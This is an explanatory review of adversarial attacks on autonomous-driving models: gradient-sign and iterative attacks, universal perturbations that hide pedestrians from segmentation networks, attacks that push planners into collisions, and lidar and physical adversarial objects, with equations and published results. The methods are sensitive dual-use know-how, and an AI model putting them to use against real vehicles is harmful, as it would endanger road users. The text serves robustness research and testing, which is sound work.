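# Adversarial Attacks and Natural Perturbations Against Autonomous-Driving Models

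## How driving models work and what counts as an attack on them

An adversarial attack on a driving model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. The input may be a camera image, a radar return, or a scan from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The error may be a missed pedestrian, a lane line where the road has none, or a steering angle twenty degrees off. Shadows, reflections, and tire marks can cause the same errors without anyone intending it, and researchers study these natural perturbations alongside attacks. Research on attacks against deep networks dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find small input changes that alter a classifier's output, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

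A wrong output does not necessarily cause a crash. Other sensors, a planner, the brakes and sometimes a human driver can prevent one, and how well they do so depends mainly on the design of the system.

### Three designs and what passes between their parts

The traditional design is a modular pipeline. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and free space. Prediction estimates a likely path for each moving object, planning chooses a path for the vehicle itself, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can read what each module passes to the next, such as a box labeled "pedestrian" with a position and a speed. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write that this design is interpretable but lets errors accumulate from one module to the next. For example, if perception misses a pedestrian,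 the planner can't take that pedestrian into account. Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, uses this design.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained function from sensor input to a driving action or path. The idea is old. ALVINN did it with a three-layer network in the late 1980s, and in 2016 NVIDIA's DAVE-2 mapped raw pixels from a single front camera to steering commands. Newer versions keep recognisable stages inside. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write such a model as

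$$f(x) = f^{3}\big(\{f^{2k}(\{f^{1m}(x)\})\}\big)$$

where the $f^{1m}$ are perception modules, the $f^{2k}$ prediction modules and $f^{3}$ the planner. In UniAD, a well-known research model, two perception modules track objects and map the road, two prediction modules estimate motion and the future occupancy of space, and a fifth module plans. Mostly they exchange arrays of learned features, which nobody can check by eye.

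Developers train all five modules together by passing the error in the final path backwards through every stage. An attacker can carry the same calculation one step further, to the pixels, to find how each pixel affects the path. In a modular system, hand-written rules in the middle break the chain of derivatives this calculation needs, so attackers usually target one module.

openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software that the company comma develops for ordinary cars, shows how much the version counts. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, its developers have since 2021 shipped driving models that make no reference to lane lines. The software still detects lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on the screen. An attack that bends the detected lane line could have steered an old release and might change nothing except the display in a new one.

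A vision-language driving model also uses text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes such a model as $a_t = H(F(x))$, where $F$ is a large pretrained model that combines camera images, the vehicle's own speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and $H$ converts the result into an action. Some of these models do everything in one network. Others pass a written rationale or a rough intention from a slow language model to a faster planner, which can reject physically impossible paths. The usual reason for including language, given in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), is that a driving model without it offers no principled way to inspect its reasoning or direct it by command. A large current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New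 Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, it outputs a path, a written chain of causes, and coarse decisions such as yield or stop.

How a driving model's error is measured depends on what the model outputs. Hu and colleagues list four kinds of output: steering, throttle and brake values; a series of waypoints; a profile of speed and curvature; and words. A steering error of three degrees now is hard to compare with a position error of one metre two seconds ahead, and a false sentence is hard to compare with either.

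Commercial systems mix the designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi model with two parts: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model for complex scenes. The company also lists a safety validation step that runs while the vehicle drives. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the encoder and the vision-language model feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users.

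### Who takes over when the model is wrong

The industry uses six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering body. At Levels 0 to 2, the technology supports a driver, who must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed (SAE International chart, 2022). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task (SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). Of these higher levels, only Level 3 relies on a person to respond to a request to intervene.

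In a car with driver assistance, a person who is watching may notice a wrong steering command and correct it if there is time. In a driverless taxi, another sensor, a software check or a remote operator has to catch the error. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel by December 2025, according to Tsui's figures. An attack on a camera-based assistance system is weak evidence about how vulnerable a driverless taxi is, and vice versa.

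### The adversarial example

Take an image $x$, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and a model $m$. Add a perturbation $\tau$, a list of the same length. For a classifier, the attack succeeds when

$$m(x+\tau) \neq m(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\tau\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition limits the size of the change, and the subscript $p$ specifies how that size is measured. $L_\infty$ measures the largest change to any one pixel, $L_2$ the overall length of the change, and $L_0$ the number of pixels that change. Most early work uses $L_\infty$ with an $\epsilon$ of a few grey levels out of 255, so that a person hardly notices the change.

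Steering is a regression task, so the model outputs an angle rather than a class. Almost any change to the image moves that angle slightly, and a change of a hundredth of a degree is harmless. The attacker therefore looks for the perturbation $\tau$ within the limit that maximises $|m(x+\tau) - m(x)|$, and the tester counts the attack as successful when this difference exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) gives both definitions and an example in which an imperceptible perturbation, with $\epsilon = 2$, moves a model's steering output from 0.1° to 21°.

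These formulas compare the model's new output with its old output, while other papers, including the one on module-wise training, compare it with the correct answer. The two comparisons agree if the model was right to begin with. If it was already steering badly, a large deviation might be an improvement. Steering also has no single correct answer, since a range of angles keeps a car in its lane. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* that a moving vehicle has no correct answer to compare with, so an attacker there uses the model's own output as the reference.

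The limit on perturbation size is a proxy for whether a human would notice the change. An adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern, can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but its area is limited. Shadows have no such limits.

### Why small changes add up

A deliberately simple steering model, with made-up numbers, might take 10,000 pixels, multiply each by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 degrees per grey level, and add up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 2 grey levels and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 2, each change adds 0.002 degrees to the output, for a total of 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 degrees.

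If the sign of each pixel's change is chosen at random instead, the contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, here 100, so the output moves by about 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 degrees. Brightening the whole image by 2 levels doesn't change the output at all if the positive and negative weights balance.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a model can tolerate camera noise and still fail on a far fainter pattern. If a model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size shift it by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so the worst-case shift is about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, whatever the weights are. In the same paper, a digit-recognition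 network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

In the toy model, a shadow can cause as large an error as the attack without anyone computing it. Suppose 400 neighbouring pixels have weights of the same sign, and a shadow darkens them by 50 levels. The output again shifts by 400 × 0.001 × 50 = 20 degrees. Unlike the attacker's faint change to the whole image, the shadow is a strong change to one region, which happens to be where the weights share a sign.

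### The gradient-sign method and its iterative form

A real network has no single list of weights, but it has a gradient: the rate at which the output, or the training loss $J$, changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the gradient as if it were the weight list:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss $J$ against the label $y$, and propagates it back to the pixels. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and adds $\epsilon$ times that sign to the pixel. This requires only one backward pass. For a steering model, the attacker can replace $J$ with the predicted angle or its negative, depending on which way they want the car to turn. On handwritten digits, the method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% with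 changes that left the digits easy for people to read.

Researchers dispute how well the linear explanation fits deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like one linear model near a given image and like another a little further away. If the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which they do not, and in which the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries between pieces than a random direction does. This is evidence against the explanation for real networks, but the attack still works, and the toy example still shows how small aligned changes add up.

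If the function bends along the way, it makes sense to recompute the gradient as one goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did so with small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}$$

After each step, the clipping pulls every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step method halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest limit tested, 2 grey levels. Raising the limit reduced accuracy little further until the noise began to destroy the picture. The iterative versions produced finer perturbations that misled the classifier more often. One variant pushed each image towards the class the model scored as least likely. This is a targeted attack, as is forcing a car to steer left rather than right.

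Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated all this as the optimisation problem of finding the highest loss within a set of allowed perturbations. Their projected gradient descent takes the same steps, returns to the allowed set after each one, and starts again from many random points. The final losses from 100,000 starting points per image clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They used small images of digits and objects, so this remains a conjecture for driving scenes. The method itself does carry over. Bär and colleagues applied the iterative attack, with a limit of 8 grey levels, to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and the label map changed drastically in the hand-picked image they show.

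### Four questions that sort the cases

The cases in this literature differ in who or what causes the change, where it enters, how many inputs and models it works on, and what counts as success.

A perturbation may come from an attacker, a tester looking for faults, or natural conditions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. That is often enough, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls everything in between grey-box, including the case where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Papers don't all use these terms the same way, so the label alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be. For example, the "black-box" attacker in the work on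 module-wise training knows the architecture and computes the noise on a model of the same type, which is grey-box in NIST's terms.

An attacker can alter the image data, change the physical scene, or send a false signal to a sensor. Altering image data gives control over every pixel but requires access to the vehicle's computer or its communications. Bär and colleagues name sensor data shared between vehicles as one possible route. A sticker on a sign needs no such access, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still misled the classifier.

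Some perturbations work on only one image, while a universal perturbation misleads a model on most images of a stated set. An attack can also work on models other than the one it was computed for, which is called transfer. Because attacks can transfer, an outsider can train or download a substitute, attack it with full access, and try the result on the target. Open driving models give attackers more substitutes to choose from. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run on board, but only experiments can show whether attacks on such a teacher transfer to its students.

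An attack may count as successful if it causes a wrong output from one model or a wrong result from the whole vehicle, and the kind of test limits which of these a study can show. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded inputs, so the model's steering output does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and changes what the sensors receive next. A heading error of 2 degrees at 15 metres per second carries a car sideways by about half a metre every second. From the new position, the model may steer back, or it may receive a view unlike anything in its training data and drift further. An open-loop test shows neither outcome, so it can make a one-frame error look dangerous even if the model would have corrected it, and it can miss a small error that compounds.

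Closed-loop tests of attacks would endanger people if run on public roads, so most researchers run them in simulation. They usually use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that renders a town and its traffic, generates the vehicle's sensor data, and moves the vehicle according to the model's output.

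## Universal perturbations: one change that misleads a model on most images

In the toy steering model, whose output is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, the attacker's pattern adds 20 degrees to the steering angle whatever the image shows. The change in output, $m(x+\tau)-m(x)$, is the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel, so it doesn't depend on the original image. An attacker can therefore compute the pattern once and add it to every frame of every drive. The effect is slightly weaker only when some pixels are already too close to black or white to change by the full amount.

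A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so a perturbation computed for one image is not guaranteed to work on another. The gradient attacks described so far therefore compute a new perturbation for each image. This is a serious drawback when attacking a moving car, whose camera delivers new images many times a second. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so the attacker can compute it in advance.

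### The definition and the algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require two things of a perturbation $v$:

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(m(x+v)\neq m(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

One condition limits the perturbation's size in the usual way. The other sets a minimum fooling rate by requiring the perturbation to change the model's label with probability at least $1-\delta$ for an image $x$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the perturbation must change the label of at least 80% of images. Whether a perturbation is universal depends on $\mu$, so one that is universal for daytime street scenes can fail at night.

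The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through the training images one at a time. If $x_i+v$ already gets a different label from $x_i$, it moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change $\Delta v_i$ that moves $x_i+v$ across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the network's label changes. It adds $\Delta v_i$ to $v$ and cuts the result back to the size limit. That cut can undo progress on earlier images, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once the fooling rate on the training set reaches $1-\delta$.

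### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked six image classifiers, all from 2016 or earlier, so their results are dated. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, and tested it on 50,000 validation photographs not used to compute it. The perturbations changed the predicted label for 93.7% of the validation images with VGG-F, 93.3% with CaffeNet, 84.0% with ResNet-152, and between 77.8% and 78.9% with the other three. Rates on the training images were almost identical.

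The attack needs little data. A perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the label GoogLeNet assigned to more than 30% of validation images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists later methods, such as Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP, that use no training images.

Most of the perturbed images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, even though the algorithm was not set to target them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these classes take up large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

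The perturbations also transferred to other networks, especially similar ones. A perturbation computed for CaffeNet changed 74.0% of VGG-F's labels, and one computed for VGG-19 changed 73.5% of VGG-16's. Between less similar networks, the rates ranged from 39% to 64%. The perturbation computed for VGG-16 transferred best, changing at least 55% of the labels on every other network. An attacker with no access to the target network would have lost only part of the effect.

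An obvious defense is to train the network on perturbed images, a simple form of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

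One reason is that a network has many universal perturbations, so training against ten of them leaves many others. Just shuffling the order of the training images produced different perturbations, and the normalised inner product between any two was at most 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

### Why one direction works for many images

A linear classifier with two classes is slightly harder to attack this way than the linear steering model. Its decision boundary is flat, and a fixed vector $v$ pushes every image in the same direction, so it moves images of one class across the boundary and images of the other class further from it. If the classes are balanced, one vector can fool at most half the images. The steering model has no decision boundary, so a 20-degree shift of the predicted angle to the same side counts as an error on every image.

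In a deep network, each image $x$ has its own vector $r(x)$, the smallest change that moves it across the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these vectors for many validation images and found that most lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. If the vectors pointed in unrelated directions, no small fixed perturbation would do better than random noise. The researchers then compared three perturbations of the same length on CaffeNet. A random vector changed 10% of labels, a random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 main directions changed nearly 38% on images not used to find the subspace, and the algorithm's perturbation changed 85%.

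Shared directions explain part of the effect, but not the gap between 38% and 85%. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), examines how much flat decision boundaries can explain. If the shortest paths from images to their boundaries lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, then a universal direction exists along which the perturbation needs a length of order $\sqrt{k}$ times the distance from an image to its boundary. Random noise needs a length of order $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, while for $k=100$, $\sqrt{k}$ is 10. However, the result lets each image use either $+v$ or $-v$, so it doesn't explain how a single fixed $v$ can also mislead the model on images that need $-v$. In real networks, $k$ is also too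 large for the bound to explain perturbations as small as the ones the algorithm finds.

Curvature fills the gap. Suppose the boundary bends round an image like a circle of radius 5, and the image sits 1 unit inside it. A step at right angles to the shortest way out leaves the circle after $\sqrt{5^2-4^2}=3$ units, and it does so in either direction. Beside a flat wall the same step would never cross. If many images have boundaries that bend round them along the same direction, one vector along that direction takes all of them out, whichever side they started on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that a universal perturbation then exists with length of at most about

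$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature and $k$ the number of dimensions in which most directions are curved like this. More curvature means a smaller perturbation.

They tested this on LeNet, a small network, using the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. From 100 images they estimated which directions are most curved on average, then drew random vectors from the subspace of those directions. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the original algorithm did with at least 2,000 training images. Random directions in the full image space were almost flat. The curved subspaces of different networks also overlapped, which fits the transfer results.

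This seems to contradict the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The conflict matters less for steering models, which output an angle and so have no boundary between classes. For them, the important question is whether the gradients at different images share a component. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared component and one specific to its image. Averaging over $N$ images keeps the shared component, while the image-specific components largely cancel, shrinking by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Attacks on driving models mostly rely on some version of this average.

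### Removing the pedestrians from a street scene

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) showed that universal perturbations exist for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. This wasn't obvious beforehand, since neighbouring output pixels depend on overlapping parts of the input and the attacker can't choose the perturbation separately for each. The paper also showed that an attacker can choose what the network outputs. The experiments tested the network FCN-8s on Cityscapes, a set of photographs from drives through 44 cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation.

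With a static target, the attacker wants the network to output the same label map, taken from some other street, for every image. With a dynamic target, the attacker wants the network's usual output with the pedestrians removed. Metzen and colleagues built dynamic targets by deleting the pedestrian pixels from the network's own prediction and giving each one the label of the nearest remaining pixel, so a person on a pavement is relabeled as pavement or as the wall behind.

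The update is the iterative gradient-sign step with an average in the middle:

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\Big\{v-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x J\big(x_n+v,\;y_n^{\text{target}}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

The sign in front of $\alpha$ is negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss against the target $y_n^{\text{target}}$. Metzen and colleagues also ignored pixels that the model already gave the target label with more than 75% confidence, since raising that confidence further could make it harder to change pixels that did not yet have the target label.

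With the perturbation limited to 10 grey levels, the network gave 91.0% of pixels in the validation images the static target's label. With a limit of 2 levels, it still did so for 60.9%. The perturbation has visible edges where the target scene has buildings and fences, and when the network was given only the perturbation, it output something close to the target scene. The static target is a rather poor attack on a car, because a predicted street scene that stays the same while the car moves is easy to notice. Metzen and colleagues had in mind attacks on fixed surveillance cameras.

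Hiding pedestrians is more worrying, and it was harder. Pedestrians fill few pixels, so optimizing an unweighted loss mostly preserved the background and hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. Putting nearly all the weight on pedestrian pixels raised this to 92%, but the share of background pixels that kept their labels fell from 96% to 86%.

The other difficulty was overfitting. A perturbation has as many free values as the image, so it can fit the particular pedestrians in the training set. Metzen and colleagues therefore optimised a tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeated it across the 1,024-by-512 image, which halved the number of free values. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in unseen images but damaged the background more. The 512-by-512 tile hid 100% of pedestrian pixels in the training images and 92% in the validation images.

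These percentages are shares of pixels, so the remaining 8% could be thin fragments of every pedestrian or a few whole pedestrians, and a braking system might respond very differently to the two cases. One in seven background pixels also changed its label, and Metzen and colleagues concede that a person looking closely at the patchy result would probably become suspicious.

The same perturbations were only modestly less effective on CamVid, another set of street scenes, where they hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. Metzen and colleagues also tested the static-target perturbation on another network, PSPNet, measuring intersection over union (the overlap between two label maps divided by their combined area). The perturbation reduced PSPNet's score against the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it did not make the network output the attacker's chosen scene,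 against which the score was only 9.5%.

Universal attacks on object detectors, which output boxes rather than labelled pixels, came a little later. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) adapted an existing algorithm that goes through a set of images, building up a single perturbation until the detector finds nothing in most of them. The original algorithm also raised the score of the "background" class, but the adaptation drops that step because some detectors have no such class.

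### UniAda: one perturbation for steering and speed

The attacks on segmentation target only perception. UniAda, by Zhang and colleagues, attacks two control outputs of end-to-end models at once. Its preprint dates from April 2026, but *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* published the work in 2024. The newest method in its comparison is from 2023, and two of its three target models, CILR and CILRS, date from 2019.

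For each control $i$, steering or acceleration, the attacker picks a direction $d_i=\pm1$, such as right rather than left, and minimises

$$L_i(x,\tau)=\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d_i\,[m_i(x+\tau)-m_i(x)]}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is small when the output has moved far in the chosen direction and large when it has moved the wrong way. Because of the exponential, frames on which the attack is doing badly have the steepest gradients and so dominate the search. That suits a perturbation that has to work on a whole video.

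The joint loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the two controls, $a_S L_S + a_A L_A$, added up over all frames. With fixed weights, one control usually dominates the search because it is easier to disturb. UniAda therefore adjusts the weights at each step. It compares how far each loss has fallen from its starting value and how large each loss's gradient is with respect to the perturbation, then shifts weight towards the control that has progressed less. In one simulated video, the speed error grew first while steering barely changed. The weights then shifted towards steering, the steering error rose, and the balance settled after about 600 steps.

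Zhang and colleagues used 14 short videos of 15 to 66 frames, half from the CARLA simulator and half from real drives. They computed one perturbation per video, aiming to make the car steer right and accelerate. MotionTransformer, the third target model, takes both camera images and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Their average errors were:

| Model | Videos | Limit (grey levels) | Steering error | Speed error |
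|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 5 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

Adaptive weights made the attack more effective. With equal weights, the steering error on CILRS was 22.2°, and the speed error on MotionTransformer was only 1.1 km/h. The attack affected MotionTransformer's steering much less than that of the other two models, perhaps because it altered the camera images but not the optical flow, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. MotionTransformer was also the only model they tested on real footage, so it is unclear whether the model is more robust or real footage is harder to attack.

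Two of UniAda's wins probably come from a better search, rather than from any inherent advantage of fixed or joint perturbations. UniAda beat an attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame (29.2° against 16.6° on CILRS), and it beat a version of itself that targeted steering alone (23.7°). All the methods worked under the same size limit, so the per-frame attack could have used the universal perturbation on every frame, and the steering-only version could have used the joint one. If every search had found the best perturbation available, neither method could have lost by much.

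UniAda's perturbation is universal in a weaker sense, because its errors were measured on the same frames used to compute it. The ImageNet and Cityscapes experiments tested on unseen images. Misleading a model on 40 similar, consecutive frames of one street is much easier than misleading it on 500 unseen scenes. UniAda's results are also open-loop, meaning that the altered outputs did not move a vehicle.

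### Newer planners

For recent end-to-end models the best evidence comes from Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*. They attacked four planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths and drive the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, and the three variants of a planner called GTRS have between 4,096 and 16,384. Their attack, DERAIL, adds up to 8 grey levels to the front camera image and pushes the chosen path forwards, sideways or into sudden braking. They compared one fixed perturbation, computed in advance and added to every frame, with a new perturbation for each frame. The share of scenes in which the planned path led to an at-fault collision was:

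| Planner | No attack | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.9% | 34.7% | 44.3% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.7% | 44.7% | 54.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.8% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.1% | 15.2% | 37.3% |

For three of the four planners, the fixed perturbation kept most of the attack's effect. GTRS-Dense was fairly robust to it. That planner combines several safety-related scores over the longest list of candidates, but GTRS-Aug also combines such scores, over a shorter list, so the cause isn't clear. On GTRS-DP, the fixed perturbation lowered the overall driving score by 75.6%, slightly more than the per-frame attack's 73.8%. Bouzidi and colleagues take this as a sign of a direction that generalises unusually well across frames. It could equally mean that 20 steps of search per frame were too few, or that the attack's loss is an imperfect proxy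 for the driving score.

The NAVSIM benchmark computes the collisions by simulating the vehicle along the planned path and checking it against recorded traffic. Bouzidi and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation, but the planner never receives a new camera image from the position the attack has led the vehicle to, so it cannot correct its course.

Their headline success rates deserve caution too, because an attack counts as successful if the driving score falls at all. By that measure, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug on one recorded drive, without changing the collision rate.

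### Universal over what?

Researchers use "universal" in at least four senses. UniAda's perturbations are universal over the frames of one video. The ImageNet and Cityscapes perturbations are universal over images of a certain kind, including unseen ones, as in the original definition. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised patches separately for each recorded drive and tested them on scenes from the same drive, so their patches are closer to UniAda's sense.

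A universal perturbation must work across images but need not work across models, although some writers use the term that way. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, for example, introduces universal perturbations as ones that affect a wide range of architectures. In the driving results, perturbations that worked on new images transferred poorly to new models, even closely related ones. The UniAda perturbations computed for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, its close relative. Bouzidi and colleagues found that a perturbation which cut GTRS-DP's driving score from 0.87 to 0.09 only lowered GTRS-Dense's from 0.86 to 0.78, though the two models share an image encoder and much else. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family. One reason they give is that the two process images at different resolutions, so resizing alters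 a fine pixel pattern differently in each.

That is much weaker than the 39% to 74% on ImageNet or the collapse of PSPNet. The attacker needs less in those tasks, since any change of label counts on ImageNet and any damage to the label map counted against PSPNet, whereas an attack on a planner has to make it select a specific worse path. An attacker who knows only that a car runs some end-to-end planner therefore can't expect a perturbation from an open model to work on it. Bouzidi and colleagues think optimising against several models at once would improve transfer, but they did not test it.

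The remaining sense is universality over viewing angles, which matters most for physical objects. Lidar research took this up early. The points in a lidar scan fall differently in every scene, so an attacker has no fixed grid on which to add a fixed pattern, but the shape of an object can stay fixed. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an object that was optimised over many orientations and positions, 3D-printed, and tested by driving past it with a lidar. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, computed a single shape that hides whatever vehicle carries it on the roof, with a success rate of 80%. That shape is also universal over target vehicles.

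Detectors that combine lidar with a camera face the same kind of attack. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) used one textured object for every host vehicle and scene. The object made the detector miss real objects and report ones that weren't there. Altering the lidar input alone produced very weak attacks, so most of the vulnerability came from the camera input.

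*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) combines gradients across objects into a universal saliency map, which marks where on an object a lidar detector is most sensitive. The attack then removes or shifts points within a narrow cone of the scan. Only the map is universal, because the change to the points still depends on the scan.

### Does the attacker need to write to the camera's image data?

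An attacker needs access to the digital image to apply the pixel perturbations. Metzen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their method requires precise control of the digital image and so doesn't directly give a physical attack. Bouzidi and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts the camera feed. The objection is that somebody with that much access has simpler options than adding a faint pattern, such as blanking the image, replaying an old one or, if the intrusion reaches far enough into the vehicle, sending steering commands directly.

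This criticism of the threat model is largely right, and the answers to it are fairly narrow. Most checks would catch a blank image, but a change of a few grey levels leaves a picture that looks normal to a remote operator or an investigator reading the logs. Adding a stored pattern also takes almost no computing, only one addition per pixel. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds on a desktop graphics card to compute a perturbation for a single frame, which is far too slow for a live camera. Bär and colleagues point to sensor data shared between vehicles as a route for the attack, and an intruder using it would not need to be inside the car.

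Other attacks alter the image without write access, but they can't set individual pixels to chosen values, which the perturbations above require. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues simulated two such attacks in closed-loop CARLA tests, one using sound waves to blur the camera image and the other using electromagnetic interference to distort it.

Even if the objection is entirely correct, the finding about the models stands. One faint pattern can change the output for most scenes, so the weakness lies in something the model does across scenes and not in a few unlucky images. This is useful to a tester, who owns the model and has full access to it. It also matters for physical attacks, because anyone who puts a pattern into a real scene has to choose the pattern before knowing which images the camera will take. Patterns on billboards and patches against vision-language driving models therefore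 have to work across many images, while covering only a small area and being seen from changing distances.

The finding doesn't easily carry over to accidental faults such as a scratched lens or a defective sensor. These faults also add much the same pattern to every frame, but nobody has aligned that pattern with the model's sensitive directions, so it is closer to the random vector in the CaffeNet comparison than to the universal perturbation.

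## Stickers, patches and road markings that work in the physical world

Physical attacks are difficult partly because the camera's image of a sticker on a road sign changes as the car moves. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists other obstacles: light and weather vary, attackers can't control the background, printers reproduce some colours badly and others not at all, and a change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record.

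### Expectation over transformation

Distance alone ruins a finely detailed pattern. If neighbouring points are alternately 2 grey levels brighter and darker than they should be, then from twice as far away each camera pixel covers four of them and the changes average to zero. A pattern of broad blotches would lose very little. The attacker should therefore look from the start for a pattern that works on average over all the views the camera might get.

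Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into an algorithm, expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as random rotations, changes of size and brightness, and camera noise, and then solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big] < \epsilon .$$

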